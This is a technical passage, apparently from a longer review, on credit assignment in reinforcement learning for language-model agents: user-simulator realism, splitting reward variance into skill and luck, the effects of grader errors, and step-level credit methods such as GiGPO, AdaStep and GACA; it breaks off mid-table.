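The same simulator can behave differently each time it plays the same customer. Seshadri and colleagues repeated the 115 retail tasks three times with each of four simulators, and the standard deviation of the success rate ranged from 1.2 to 3.5 percentage points. This variation includes the agent's randomness as well as the customer's. Averaging over more conversations reduces the effect of both.

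Averaging does not remove a consistent difference between simulated customers and real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in the 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8 per cent of the time.

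Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap to simulators that cooperate too readily. GPT-4o was polite in 49 per cent of its turns, compared with 15 per cent for people, and almost never wrote the short messages that made up 29 per cent of people's turns. Simulators also tended to give more details at once than people and to complain less when the agent made a mistake.

Zhou and colleagues collected three batches of human conversations and compared success rates on tasks of similar difficulty. The rates differed between batches by an average of 8.1 percentage points. Each of the 16 simulators in the main results differed from people by an average of between 9.6 and 22.0 points, so the best simulators differed from people only slightly more than groups of people differed from one another.

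Seshadri and colleagues found that an agent's success rate with simulated customers was lower than its rate with people on some tasks and higher on others. They chose 18 retail tasks according to how often a GPT-4o agent had succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer. On the tasks it had failed all five times, the agent succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded 60 per cent of the time with the simulated customer, it succeeded 39.0 per cent of the time with people. Some of these differences could come from how the tasks were chosen. An agent with a true success rate of 20 per cent fails all five attempts about a third of the time, so its next results would look better even with the same simulator.

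Real customers also differ from one another. In the same experiment, the agent succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A simulator could match the average and still represent one of these groups badly.

A more lifelike simulated customer does not necessarily produce more realistic results. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) tested several ways of giving simulators a personality. One method, PPol, made GPT-5.4 Mini much harder to distinguish from a person. But the agent's success rate with that simulator differed from its rate with people by 22 points, compared with 9 points when GPT-5.4 Mini had no added personality.

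In group-relative training, a simulator that gets the overall success rate wrong does less harm than one that changes which actions work best. If a simulator raised the reward of every action equally, subtracting the group mean would cancel the increase. But if the booking agent's simulated customer always volunteers the date, the agent will earn the same reward whether or not it asks, and training will not teach it to ask. Real customers who leave out the date will then get worse service.

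### Deciding who caused a failure

A simulated customer's reply depends on what the agent has just said, so unlike a random tool fault, it cannot be drawn before the run starts as part of the environment schedule. Reusing the simulator's random seed would not reproduce the conversation if the agent phrased its question differently.

Suppose the booking agent is equally likely to ask for the date clearly or vaguely. The customer gives the right date 95 per cent of the time after a clear question and 60 per cent after a vague one, and the booking succeeds only if the date is right. The expected reward is 0.775. Pan and Schölkopf's division into skill and luck still works, as long as luck means the difference in reward between the customer's actual reply and the average reply to the same question.

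| Question | Date given | Reward | Skill (A) | Luck (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Right | 1 | +0.175 | +0.05 |
| Clear | Wrong | 0 | +0.175 | −0.95 |
| Vague | Right | 1 | −0.175 | +0.40 |
| Vague | Wrong | 0 | −0.175 | −0.60 |

The agent's question influences whether the customer gives a wrong date. If the training procedure discarded the runs with wrong dates, every remaining run would succeed, and the vague question would look as good as the clear one. A baseline that used the customer's mistake would cause the same problem.

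The customer's mood raises the same problem. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Controllable User Simulation* that a customer may become frustrated because the agent gave unhelpful answers. If developers label the customer "frustrated" after reading the whole conversation and train a simulator on that label, the simulated customer may be frustrated with a good agent too. They recommend using traits fixed before the conversation, such as low patience, or updating the customer's state at each turn based on the conversation so far. Only the fixed traits could be part of an environment schedule.

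An example in the paper shows how labels based on outcomes can hide an improvement. An old agent recommends two products equally often. Customers buy one 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, so half of conversations end in a purchase. If a simulator draws "buys" or "does not buy" at this old rate, a new agent that always recommends the better product will still make a sale half the time. With real customers, it would make a sale 80 per cent of the time.

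Seshadri and colleagues tried to assign blame for failed conversations by reading 45 with simulated customers and 45 with people, matched by task difficulty.

| Cause of failure | Simulated customer | Human customer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

Human users caused a larger share of the failures than simulated users did. Seshadri and colleagues suggest that people more often speak ambiguously, misunderstand the agent or follow only part of their instructions. The experiment itself may have caused some of these failures, because participants were acting out someone else's request, and a person returning their own shoes is less likely to forget what they wanted.

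Kantharuban and Mueller used a language model to help assign failures to the agent, the customer or the environment. Researchers refined the categories by reviewing three batches of 100 conversations, the last of which needed only one correction. Kantharuban and Mueller then paired human conversations with simulated versions of the same task and examined the pairs in which both failed. Agreement on the cause of failure was poor, with macro-F1 scores (an average of accuracy across the three categories, where 1 is perfect) between 0.20 and 0.38. Random guessing would score about 0.33 if the three causes were equally common. The study did not compare two people attempting the same task, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the simulators and how much from ordinary variation between conversations.

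A language model judging a conversation can also miss the customer's mistakes. In telecoms, Jain and Sandhu could check the customer's tool calls directly. In 54 of 658 conversations, the customer had failed to take a required action, such as changing a phone setting. The language model had passed the customer on every requirement in 23 of those 54.

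## Measuring how much of an outcome was luck

Developers can measure how much of the variation in reward comes from the environment by running the same task many times, rather than judging failures one at a time. To do this, they need to control the environment's random events, because otherwise repeated runs show how much the reward varies but much less about why.

### Splitting the variance

We can group all the possible runs of one policy on one task by environment schedule, so that every run in a group faces the same faults, delays and grader errors. The average reward differs between groups because some schedules are harder than others. Rewards also differ within a group because the model samples its actions.

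Let m(ω) be the average reward under schedule ω, and V the average over all runs. The gap between one run's reward and V then has two parts:

R − V = (R − m(ω)) + (m(ω) − V)

Squaring both sides and averaging over all runs gives the variance of the reward on the left. On the right, the product of the two parts averages to zero, because within any one schedule m(ω) − V is constant and R − m(ω) averages to zero. What remains is the law of total variance:

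Var(R) = Var(m(ω)) + E[Var(R | ω)]

Var(m(ω)) is the variance between schedules, and E[Var(R | ω)] is the average variance within a schedule. The luck share, which Sakib writes as λ, is the variance between schedules divided by the total:

λ = Var(m(ω)) / Var(R)

The booking example has only two schedules, a healthy tool and a faulty one.

| Tool | Average reward | Variance of the reward |
|---|---|---|
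| Healthy | 1 | 0 |
| Faulty | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The two schedule averages are each 0.25 from the overall average of 0.75, so the variance between schedules is 0.25² = 0.0625. The average variance within a schedule is 0.125. The total variance is therefore 0.1875, and the luck share is 0.0625 / 0.1875, or 1/3.

Only half of the other two-thirds is due to skill alone. Careful runs earn 1 on average and hasty runs 0.5, so the choice of method by itself accounts for a variance of 0.0625. The other 0.0625 comes from the interaction between the method and the tool, because the choice of method matters only when the tool is faulty. If the environment includes a simulated customer, the two-thirds also includes the chance in the customer's replies, since a schedule drawn in advance cannot determine them.

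In extreme cases, the remainder can be entirely luck. Suppose only one of two booking sites is working, each is equally likely to be the working one, and the agent picks a site at random. The average reward is 0.5 whichever site is working, so the luck share is zero, even though the agent had no way of knowing which site to pick.

The luck share also changes with the policy, even when the tool's reliability stays the same. If the booking agent picks the careful method with probability p, the average reward is 1 with a healthy tool and p with a faulty one, and the luck share is (1 − p) / (1 + p). It falls from 1 for an agent that is always hasty to about 0.05 for one that is careful nine times out of ten.

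### Estimating the luck share from runs

To measure the luck share, developers need a simulator that can repeat a schedule while the model samples again. The procedure for one task is as follows.

1. Freeze the policy, and draw K schedules.
2. Run the agent M times under each schedule.
3. Average the M rewards under each schedule to get K schedule means, then average those to get the overall mean.
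4. Add up the squared differences between the schedule means and the overall mean, multiply by M and divide by K − 1. This is the between mean square.
5. Add up the squared differences between each reward and its schedule mean, and divide by K(M − 1). This is the within mean square, which estimates the variance within a schedule.
6. Subtract the within mean square from the between mean square and divide by M. This estimates the variance between schedules. If it is negative, use zero.
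7. Divide the result of step 6 by the sum of that result and the within mean square.

The subtraction in step 6 is necessary because each schedule mean comes from only M runs. Even if all schedules were equally hard, their means would differ by chance.

For example, two schedules with four booking runs each might give these rewards.

| Tool | Rewards | Schedule mean |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
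| Faulty | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 |

The between mean square is 4 × (0.0625 + 0.0625) / 1 = 0.5, and the within mean square is 1/6. The variance between schedules is therefore (0.5 − 0.167) / 4 = 0.083, and the luck share is 0.083 / (0.083 + 0.167) = 1/3. This sample happens to match the true proportions. Two randomly drawn schedules would have the tool in the same state half the time, and the estimate would then miss the tool's effect.

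Rare events require many schedules. If an outage occurs in one schedule out of twenty, a sample of eight schedules has a 66 per cent chance of containing none. Extra runs under the same eight schedules would not lower that chance.

When the true luck share is zero, the estimate from step 6 is sometimes positive and sometimes negative by chance, so replacing only the negative estimates with zero biases the result upwards. With eight schedules and eight runs each, Sakib puts this bias at about 0.03 and reports it without correcting for it.

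### A measurement on a small agent

Sakib applied this procedure to his 2-billion-parameter back-office agent, which used thirteen tools to handle requests such as refunds and address changes. Each measurement used 16 tasks with an 8-by-8 table of runs per task, or 1,024 runs in total. Every eligible tool call had a 25 per cent chance of a fault, and about three-quarters of runs had at least one. Nearly half of the faults were brief failures that a retry could overcome, and the rest were rate limits, outages, stale reads and truncated lists. The grader made no errors in this condition.

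The luck share was between 0.33 and 0.38 before training, and between 0.44 and 0.53 after 100 steps of training under these faults. The 95 per cent intervals for the measurements before training were all entirely above 0.20, so the upward bias cannot explain those measurements.

The share rose mainly because the trained agent behaved more consistently under any given schedule. In one training run, Sakib's figures imply that the average variance within a schedule fell from about 0.11 to 0.07, while the total barely changed, from about 0.17 to 0.16. The variance between schedules therefore rose from about 0.06 to 0.09. In the booking example, improvement lowers the luck share because the careful method removes the effect of a fault entirely. Sakib's agent got better at its tasks, but faults still affected it, so they accounted for a larger share of the remaining variation in outcomes.

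Learning to handle faults was probably not the cause. Sakib also trained two agents without faults, then tested them with the same fault mixture. Their luck shares rose from 0.35 to 0.54 and from 0.38 to 0.63.

Sakib chose the faults to produce a substantial luck share, so these figures do not show how lucky or unlucky agents are on real services. The first version of the simulator gave a luck share of only 0.03, about what the estimator returns when schedules have no effect. Sakib then added outages and a limit on tool calls, and fixed several defects, including test tasks that left too little room for rewards to vary and a tool that rejected valid postal codes. The averages also leave out any task on which every run earned the same reward, because the luck share is then zero divided by zero.

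Sakib also warns that nobody has shown that the luck share predicts how much training would improve with less noise. The luck share describes the variance of rewards, but learning depends on the variance of the update, which multiplies each reward by the score.

### When nobody can repeat the schedule

Developers cannot reproduce the same faults on live websites and hosted services, but they can still repeat runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) report the largest such experiment so far in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They tested three models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, each with two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands) and two temperature settings, which control how randomly the model chooses its next token. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on every task, for a total of 60,000 runs.

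The gap between the lowest and highest of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at that standard deviation, detecting a true improvement of 2 points takes about 9 runs of the whole benchmark for each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

A benchmark score averages 500 outcomes, which hides much larger variation on single tasks. One of the agents, DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym scaffold, solved 34.4 per cent of tasks on average. In five attempts, it would solve 52.9 per cent of tasks at least once but only 15.5 per cent every time. On the other 37.4 per cent that it solved at least once, it would also fail at least once. These are the tasks group-relative training can learn from, but the mixed results do not show whether the agent or the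 environment behaved differently between attempts.

Setting the temperature to 0 looks like a way to find out. The model then always picks its most probable next token, so any variation left over should come from the environment. In all six pairings of model and scaffold, however, the standard deviation at temperature 0 was at least as large as at the usual setting. (The increases themselves mean little, because a standard deviation from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter.)

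Much of this remaining variation probably starts inside the model's computation, where rounding errors that vary with the number of requests on the server can change which token ranks first. In one example, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 wrote the same 93 tokens and then diverged while the model was still reasoning. It had not yet called any tool, so the environment cannot have caused the split. One run then searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed, while the other searched a whole directory and succeeded.

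It could still have added variation later, and the experiment does not separate the two sources. Temperature 0 also changes the agent that developers are trying to study. DeepSWE-preview with the simpler of the two scaffolds solved 31.4 per cent of tasks at its usual temperature and 20.4 per cent at temperature 0. The luck share depends on the policy, so a measurement at temperature 0 might not apply during training, when the agent samples at a higher temperature.

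Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) controlled the environment instead in *SaaS-Bench*, a benchmark of 106 office tasks that use 23 real applications, such as accounting and customer-management software. The score is the weighted share of checks that the agent's work passes. They restored every application to the same initial state before each run, but some agents' scores still varied widely on the same task.

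| Task | Agent | Scores in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Staff grievance | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.214, 0.679, 0.000 |
| Expense claim | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80, 0.70, 0.10 |
| Expense claim | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.10, 0.10, 0.70 |
| Expense claim | Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 |

These are hand-picked cases. Across the whole benchmark, the best of three runs scored about 8 points higher than a single run, averaged over four models.

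Shi, Li and colleagues conclude that randomness in the environment cannot explain the differences on the grievance task, because every run started from the same state. They attribute the differences to the model's sampling, which can send an agent down an unproductive path early on and leave it too few steps to recover. Sampling is probably the main cause, but the environment could also contribute, because resetting the hotel's database does not prevent the booking tool from timing out in some runs and not others. The same paper mentions that background processing and caching can delay an action's visible effect. A language model also grades some of the open-ended work, which could add further variation.

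Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, recommend reporting the intraclass correlation alongside accuracy. This is the same statistic as the luck share, but they group runs by question instead of by schedule. It compares the variance between questions, which reflects difficulty, with the variance among repeated runs of one question, which they call agent inconsistency. With live tools, the variance among repeated runs would also include the environment's luck, so an unreliable search service could make a consistent agent look inconsistent.

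| Design | What stays the same | What causes the remaining variation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the run | The task | Model and environment together |
| Repeat at temperature 0 | The task and the rule of picking the top token | Rounding in the model's computation, and the environment |
| Repeat after a reset | The task and the starting state | Model, plus anything random in the environment after the start |
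| Grade the same work again | The agent's finished work | Tests, graders and machines |
| Repeat each of several schedules | The task and, within each group, the schedule | Model and interaction within a group, schedule between groups |

Only the last design measures the luck share. Even with that design, separating skill from interaction would require matching the agent's choices across schedules, which is easy when the agent chooses between two named methods but hard when it writes free text.

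As a partial substitute on live services, developers could launch several runs of a task together and repeat this at many different times. The runs in one batch would share any event that lasts long enough, such as an outage or a new version of a page, so treating each batch as a schedule in the procedure above would measure the effect of these long events. Short faults would still end up in the remainder, so the result would be a lower bound on the luck share. This bound would be valid only if the runs in a batch did not interfere with one another, for instance by using up a shared rate limit.

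### From whole runs to single steps

A luck share of one-third doesn't show which decision in a run deserved credit. Pan and Schölkopf's equation, R = V + Σ A + Σ B, assigns credit to each decision by tracking the expected reward through the run. V is the expected reward at the start, each A is the change due to one of the agent's choices, and each B is the change due to the environment's response. In the hasty booking that succeeded, the agent's choice lowers the expected reward from 0.75 to 0.5 and the healthy tool raises it to 1, so the reward is 0.75 − 0.25 + 0.5.

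For longer runs, the environment's term for a response o to action a after history h is

B(h, a, o) = V(h, a, o) − E[V(h, a, o′)]

where V(h, a, o) is the expected reward once the response has arrived, and the average runs over all the responses o′ that the environment might have given. Each step begins at the expectation where the previous one ended, so all the intermediate values cancel and the terms add up to the final reward, however long the run is.

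Each A averages to zero over the agent's possible actions, and each B over the environment's possible responses, so the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the total variance. In the booking example, the A terms have a variance of 0.0625 and the B terms 0.125. By this measure, luck accounts for two-thirds of the variance, which is twice the luck share.

The luck share always leaves the interaction in the remainder, while the step-by-step version assigns it to whichever comes last, the agent's choice or the tool's state being revealed. Here the agent chooses its method first, so the interaction counts as luck. If the agent could see the tool's state before choosing, the same hasty success would be 0.75 + 0.25 + 0, because the hasty method doesn't lower the chance of success once the tool is known to be working.

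| Measure | Luck | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Luck share | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| Step by step, tool state hidden | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| Step by step, tool state visible | 0.0625 | 0.125 |

In the booking example, neither choice of site changes the expected reward, so in the step-by-step version A is zero and all the variance is luck. This result is more useful for assigning credit because it accounts for what the agent could know when it acted.

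### Learning the skill and luck terms

In practice, V, A and B all have to be estimated from runs. Pan and Schölkopf do this with a form of regression that builds on Direct Advantage Estimation (DAE), a 2022 method that estimates only V and A. For a single terminal reward without discounting, the new version looks for the values that minimise

E[(R − V − Σ A − Σ B)²]

under two constraints. In every situation, the A values must average to zero over the policy's actions. After every action, the B values must average to zero over the environment's responses. Without these constraints, the regression could fit the rewards perfectly by calling everything luck.

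In the booking example, the constraints leave four unknowns: V, the advantage a of the careful method (hasty then has −a), and the effect of a healthy tool on each method, b_c for careful and b_h for hasty. The four possible runs give four equations:

V + a + b_c = 1

V + a − b_c = 1

V − a + b_h = 1

V − a − b_h = 0

The solution is V = 0.75, a = 0.25, b_c = 0 and b_h = 0.5, which matches the true values.

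The equations assume that the tool works half the time. Suppose the training procedure wrongly assumed that it works 80 per cent of the time. The regression would still fit all four rewards perfectly, but it would give V = 0.9 and shrink the careful method's advantage, a, from 0.25 to 0.1, because the procedure would underestimate how often faults occur. A good fit to the rewards therefore does not show that the division into skill and luck is right. The method also requires accurate probabilities for the environment's responses.

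The luck term matters most when training reuses runs from an older or different policy (off-policy learning). Pan and Schölkopf give an example in which the environment ends half of all runs immediately with a reward of 0. In the other half, the agent chooses between an action that earns 1 and one that earns 0. Suppose data from a policy that picks the better action half the time are used to evaluate a policy that picks it 90 per cent of the time. The true expected reward is 0.45, but their formula for DAE without the luck term gives 0.34.

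Pan and Schölkopf didn't know the probabilities in their experiments, so they trained a separate neural network to model the environment. It sorts each change in the environment into one of 16 categories, which act as nature's possible moves, and estimates how likely each category is. They then trained agents on sequences of 8, 16 or 32 steps from MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, using 20 random seeds per game. These are the average scores with 32 steps.

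| Game | Environment | DAE without the luck term | DAE with the luck term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | Random | 822 | 1,225 |
| Asterix | Random | 215 | 269 |
| Freeway | Random | 58.8 | 62.9 |
| Breakout | Deterministic | 8,120 | 7,372 |
| Space Invaders | Deterministic | 12,560 | 14,970 |

The luck term helped in all three random games. In Asterix, the benefit was clear only with longer sequences, and with 8 steps the two versions were within the margin of error. This fits the idea that luck builds up over a run. The difference in Breakout was also within the margin of error. The luck term unexpectedly helped in Space Invaders, although a deterministic game should have no luck to account for. Pan and Schölkopf suggest that the agent cannot see everything that affects the game, so some predictable events look random to it. If so, the estimated luck includes events that the agent could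 have predicted with more information.

These experiments measured game scores, so they do not show directly how accurate the estimates of skill and luck were. The environment model also slowed training, which took about 15 hours with it and about 2 hours without it.

*Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theory to environments that the agent can only partly observe. To reduce computation, its method predicts changes in a compact internal representation instead of generating whole observations.

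The method would still be hard to apply to language-model agents. An environment model would have to estimate how likely a web page or an error message was, given everything the agent had done so far, and two runs rarely share the same history beyond the first few steps. The problem is easier in a simulator like Sakib's, where the developer sets the probability of each fault, so the method has less to learn.

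## How noisy outcomes misdirect credit over long runs

Group-relative training usually gives every action in a language-model agent's run the same advantage, because skill and luck are hard to estimate at each step. Suppose an agent makes 50 tool calls to plan a trip, the payment service goes down at call 45, and the run fails. Training then makes the 44 earlier calls less likely too, even if all of them were sound.

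Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents*, point out that two nearly identical steps can receive opposite credit because one run went wrong later and the other did not. They converted steps from early in training into numerical representations of their meaning and plotted them. Many steps from failed runs fell in the same regions as steps from successful runs. The plot illustrates the problem but does not measure how often it occurs.

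### Exposure to faults

Longer runs meet more faults. If each call fails independently with probability p, the chance that a run of n calls meets at least one fault is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Fault rate per call | 10 calls | 50 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| 2% | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| 5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

At a fault rate of 2 per cent, nearly two-thirds of 50-call runs have at least one fault. If the same number of faults came in bursts, as in an outage, fewer runs would be affected, but each affected run would have more of them.

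If the agent recovers from four faults in five, though, the chance that a fault ruins a 50-call run is 0.18 instead of 0.64.

### How many runs it takes to see one decision

An outage at call 45 is just as likely after a good decision at call 20 as after a bad one, so misplaced penalties cancel out over enough runs, though that can take a very large number of them.

Suppose one choice at call 20 raises the chance of success by 2 percentage points compared with the alternative. To measure this effect, a developer could run each alternative n times and compare the success rates. If the agent succeeds about half the time, the variance of the reward is 0.25, and the standard error of the difference is

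√(0.25/n + 0.25/n)

For a standard error of 1 percentage point, n must be 5,000. Measuring this choice therefore takes 10,000 runs, and even then the effect is only two standard errors from zero. Two such comparisons would take more than the 19,200 runs in one of Sakib's training experiments.

Training uses runs more efficiently than this because each run provides evidence about all its choices at once. A habit such as checking a booking also matters in many tasks, so evidence about it accumulates across tasks.

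Every step adds noise to the update. If a step has no effect on the outcome, its contribution, (R − b) · S, averages zero but varies from run to run. When the baseline equals the average reward, the variance of this contribution is Var(R) · E[S²]. In a 50-step run where only one decision affects the outcome, the update includes 49 of these noise terms and one useful term.

### False contrasts between correct runs

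Grading errors can make runs look different when all of them succeeded. Suppose an agent completes a task correctly in all eight runs of a group. With a perfect grader, every run gets a reward of 1 and the group contributes nothing to the update. Now suppose the grader wrongly fails each run independently with probability q. The rewards will differ unless the grader passes all eight runs or fails all eight, so the chance of a false contrast is

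1 − (1 − q)⁸ − q⁸

The probability that a group in which every run is correct has a false contrast is 0.15 when q is 0.02, 0.34 when q is 0.05 and 0.57 when q is 0.10. When Sakib trained his small back-office agent with q at 0.10, 2,080 of the 3,726 such groups (55.8 per cent) had a false contrast.

At this error rate, about two-thirds of false contrasts involve a single failed run. The mean reward is then 0.875, so the failed run is 0.875 below the mean and each of the other seven is 0.125 above it. The standard deviation is about 0.354. Dividing by it gives the failed run an advantage of −2.47 and each of the others +0.35. (Sakib uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight. With the version in the earlier booking example, the advantages would be −2.65 and +0.38.)

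Dividing by the standard deviation gives every group with mixed rewards the same overall weight. In a group of eight runs, the squared advantages always add up to 7, whether four runs really failed or the grader wrongly failed one. Without the division, they would add up to 2 in the first case and 0.875 in the second, so the grader's mistake would have less than half the weight of the real failures.

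In a group of G runs, a single failure gets an advantage of −(G − 1)/√G. This is −3.75 with 16 runs and −7.88 with 64, so larger groups penalize the failure more.

If all eight runs take the same action in the same situation, the false contrast has no net effect on that action, because −2.47 and seven times +0.35 sum to zero, apart from rounding. The penalty instead falls on whatever differed in the failed run, such as the order of its searches or the wording of a request. Training then discourages a harmless habit until results from other groups happen to offset the penalty.

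Over many groups in which every run is correct, these pushes average out, because the grader is equally likely to fail any of the runs. In groups that also contain real failures, dividing by the standard deviation can distort the average update. For example, a real failure among seven passes gets −2.47, but only −1.62 if the grader also fails one of the correct runs. Without the division, grading errors only shrink the average update.

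The false contrasts seem to have done little lasting damage in Sakib's experiment. After 100 training steps with the faulty grader, the agent's true success rate averaged 88.0 per cent over three training runs, with a range of 85.8 to 90.2 per cent. Two training runs with a perfect grader averaged 89.9 per cent. But the tasks were short. A scripted agent solved them in 6.6 calls on average, so the result may not hold for tasks that take 50 or 100 calls.

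Developers who know the grader's error rates can correct the size of the average update (see the next section), but that correction does not identify which run the grader failed by mistake. Giving all eight runs the same grading error would remove the false contrast, as a later section explains.

### Why comparing single steps does not remove luck

Some methods, such as Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO, 2025), compare individual steps as well as whole runs. When several runs of a task reach the same observation, GiGPO compares the rewards that followed, discounting rewards that took more steps to reach. It uses this comparison to calculate a step-level advantage, which it adds to the advantage of the whole run.

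The step-level advantage still depends on everything that happened after the step. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) gives an example from WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the task was to buy a pack of meat snacks in a particular flavour. Two runs reached the same product page and correctly clicked on that flavour. One completed the purchase in 8 steps. The other went back to the search results, looked at more pages and finished in 23 steps. GiGPO gave the same correct click an advantage of 3.33 in the shorter run and −1.51 in the longer one.

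An unhelpful action can also get credit for later success. In a household task, the agent had to put a cooled pot on a stove. In four runs from one group, it washed the pot, which did not cool it. One of these runs succeeded because of later actions, and GiGPO gave the washing an advantage of 4.13 in that run and −0.74 in the other three.

Wang and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the problem, and in both, the later differences came from the agent's own choices. A tool fault after the shared step would affect the credit in the same way.

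Their method, AdaStep, gives less weight to step-level credit when it is unreliable. For each shared observation, the weight is

w = Var(Q) / Var(R)

Here Var(Q) is the variance in expected reward across the actions the policy might choose at that point, and Var(R) is the total variance of the reward from that point on. The value of w ranges from 0, when the choice of action makes no difference to the reward, to 1, when the reward depends only on that choice.

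In the booking example, the choice of method accounts for a variance of 0.0625 out of 0.1875, so w is 1/3.

| Method | Tool | True advantage | Reward minus 0.75 | After AdaStep's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | healthy | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.08 |
| Careful | faulty | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.08 |
| Hasty | healthy | −0.25 | +0.25 | +0.08 |
| Hasty | faulty | −0.25 | −0.75 | −0.25 |

AdaStep's weight reduces the mean squared error of the credit from 0.125 to 0.042. But it multiplies every value in the group by the same number, so a lucky hasty run still gets the same credit as a careful one.

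Wang and colleagues tested the weights on 3,666 groups of WebShop steps, with the steps in each group sharing an observation. They repeatedly split the rewards for each action into two halves. One half supplied the step credits and AdaStep's weight, and the other supplied a reference value for each action. They measured how far the credits were from the reference values and how much the credit for the same action varied. Both measures are relative to the total variance of the rewards.

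| Measure | GiGPO | AdaStep |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in credit for the same action | 0.1576 | 0.0564 |
| Squared error against the reference | 0.3313 | 0.2180 |

The squared error fell by about a third. It is a more informative measure than the variation, because giving every step zero credit would eliminate the variation. Wang and colleagues call the squared error a proxy because the reference values are estimates from a limited number of runs.

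AdaStep also achieved higher average success rates than GiGPO in all the main comparisons, by 0.5 to 9.4 percentage points across three models and three simulated environments. These environments reproduce their states exactly, so most of the later randomness probably came from the agent's sampling. The experiments therefore do not show how well AdaStep handles tool faults.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares whole-run and step-level credit more directly. Its method, GACA, mixes the two at each step. It gives more weight to step-level credit when the model's response was unusually improbable for that run, which suggests that the model had several real alternatives. These are the success rates of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks.

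| Credit used in training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Whole run only | 85.94% |
| Single steps only | 84.60% |
| Best fixed mixture (half and half) | 93.05% |
| GACA | 96.88% |
| GACA with its weights shuffled within each run | 88.54% |

Step-level credit alone did no better than whole-run credit alone, but a mixture of the two did much better. This is probably because the two kinds of credit have different errors, so combining them cancels some of the noise. The evidence for GACA's own weights is weaker because it comes from one training run, and the researchers picked the version of the model that scored highest on the same evaluations they report.

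GACA's weights also depend on how uncertain the model was, which is a poor measure of how unreliable the environment was. An agent may be very sure about calling a tool that fails half the time.

### Hidden differences behind the same observation

Two runs can show the agent the same page while their hidden conditions differ. Suppose two booking agents reach identical confirmation pages and each send a single request. The booking service is working in one run, but an outage has begun in the other. The agents took the same action, but their bookings had different chances of success. The GACA paper acknowledges a related problem, which is that matching steps by observation can group steps with different histories. For instance, only one of the agents may have checked the dates earlier.

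These hidden differences mostly add noise, because a baseline computed from the other runs does not change the average update if the runs do not affect one another.

Requiring the runs to share more of their history would make the comparisons fairer but leave fewer runs to compare. In one sample of GACA's ALFWorld runs, 96.3 per cent of steps had the same observation as at least one other step in the group. Exact matches are probably much rarer on live websites, where prices, advertisements and search results change. When GACA finds no match, it compares the step with all the steps from runs of the same task, most of which were taken in different situations.

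Xu and colleagues avoid the need for exact matches by using a language model to compare the steps of a failed run with those of a successful run of the same task. They add credit for steps that resemble new progress in the successful run. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, this method reached a success rate of 93.7 per cent on ALFWorld and 74.8 per cent on WebShop, compared with published results of 86.7 and 65.0 per cent for GiGPO. But if the successful run was lucky, a failed run can earn credit for resembling it. For example, a hasty booking that failed would gain credit for matching one that happened to work.

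### Imitating lucky successes

The errors described so far come mainly from variance, which shrinks as the number of runs grows. Selecting runs by their outcome can also cause bias, which more data does not remove.

A common way to train an agent is to run it many times, discard the failed runs and fine-tune a model to reproduce the successful ones. In the booking example, 1,000 runs would contain about 500 careful successes, 250 hasty successes and 250 hasty failures. A model that imitates the 750 successes learns to be careful 2/3 of the time and hasty 1/3 of the time. Its expected reward is 0.83, above the original agent's 0.75 but below the 1 it would get by always being careful. A million runs would give the same proportions.

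Discarding failures removes the evidence against the hasty method, because the tool works in half of all hasty runs but in every hasty run that remains.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba analysed this problem in return-conditioned policies in *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022). These models learn to predict which action an agent took, given its situation and the total reward it went on to earn. To use one, a developer specifies a high reward and follows the predicted actions. Decision Transformer (2021) is the best-known example.

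Their simplest case is a game with three actions. One always pays 1, and the other two are gambles that lose money on average. The training data contain each action equally often. One of the gambles pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average, so among the runs that earned 1, two-thirds took the safe action and one-third took this gamble. A model asked for a reward of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average reward is

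2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, a return-conditioned policy reliably achieves the result it is asked for if and only if selecting runs with that result leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged. The booking example violates this condition because selecting successful runs makes the tool look more reliable than it is.

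Tests of the argument used fixed collections of past play from the gambling game and two larger games. In Connect Four, the opponent had a 20 per cent chance of never playing in the rightmost column. Part of the data came from a player that always used that column, a poor strategy that wins only when the opponent fails to block it. The third game was a simplified version of 2048, a number puzzle in which new tiles appear at random. The table shows each method's best average score, out of a maximum of 1.

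| Game | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-Learning | ESPER |
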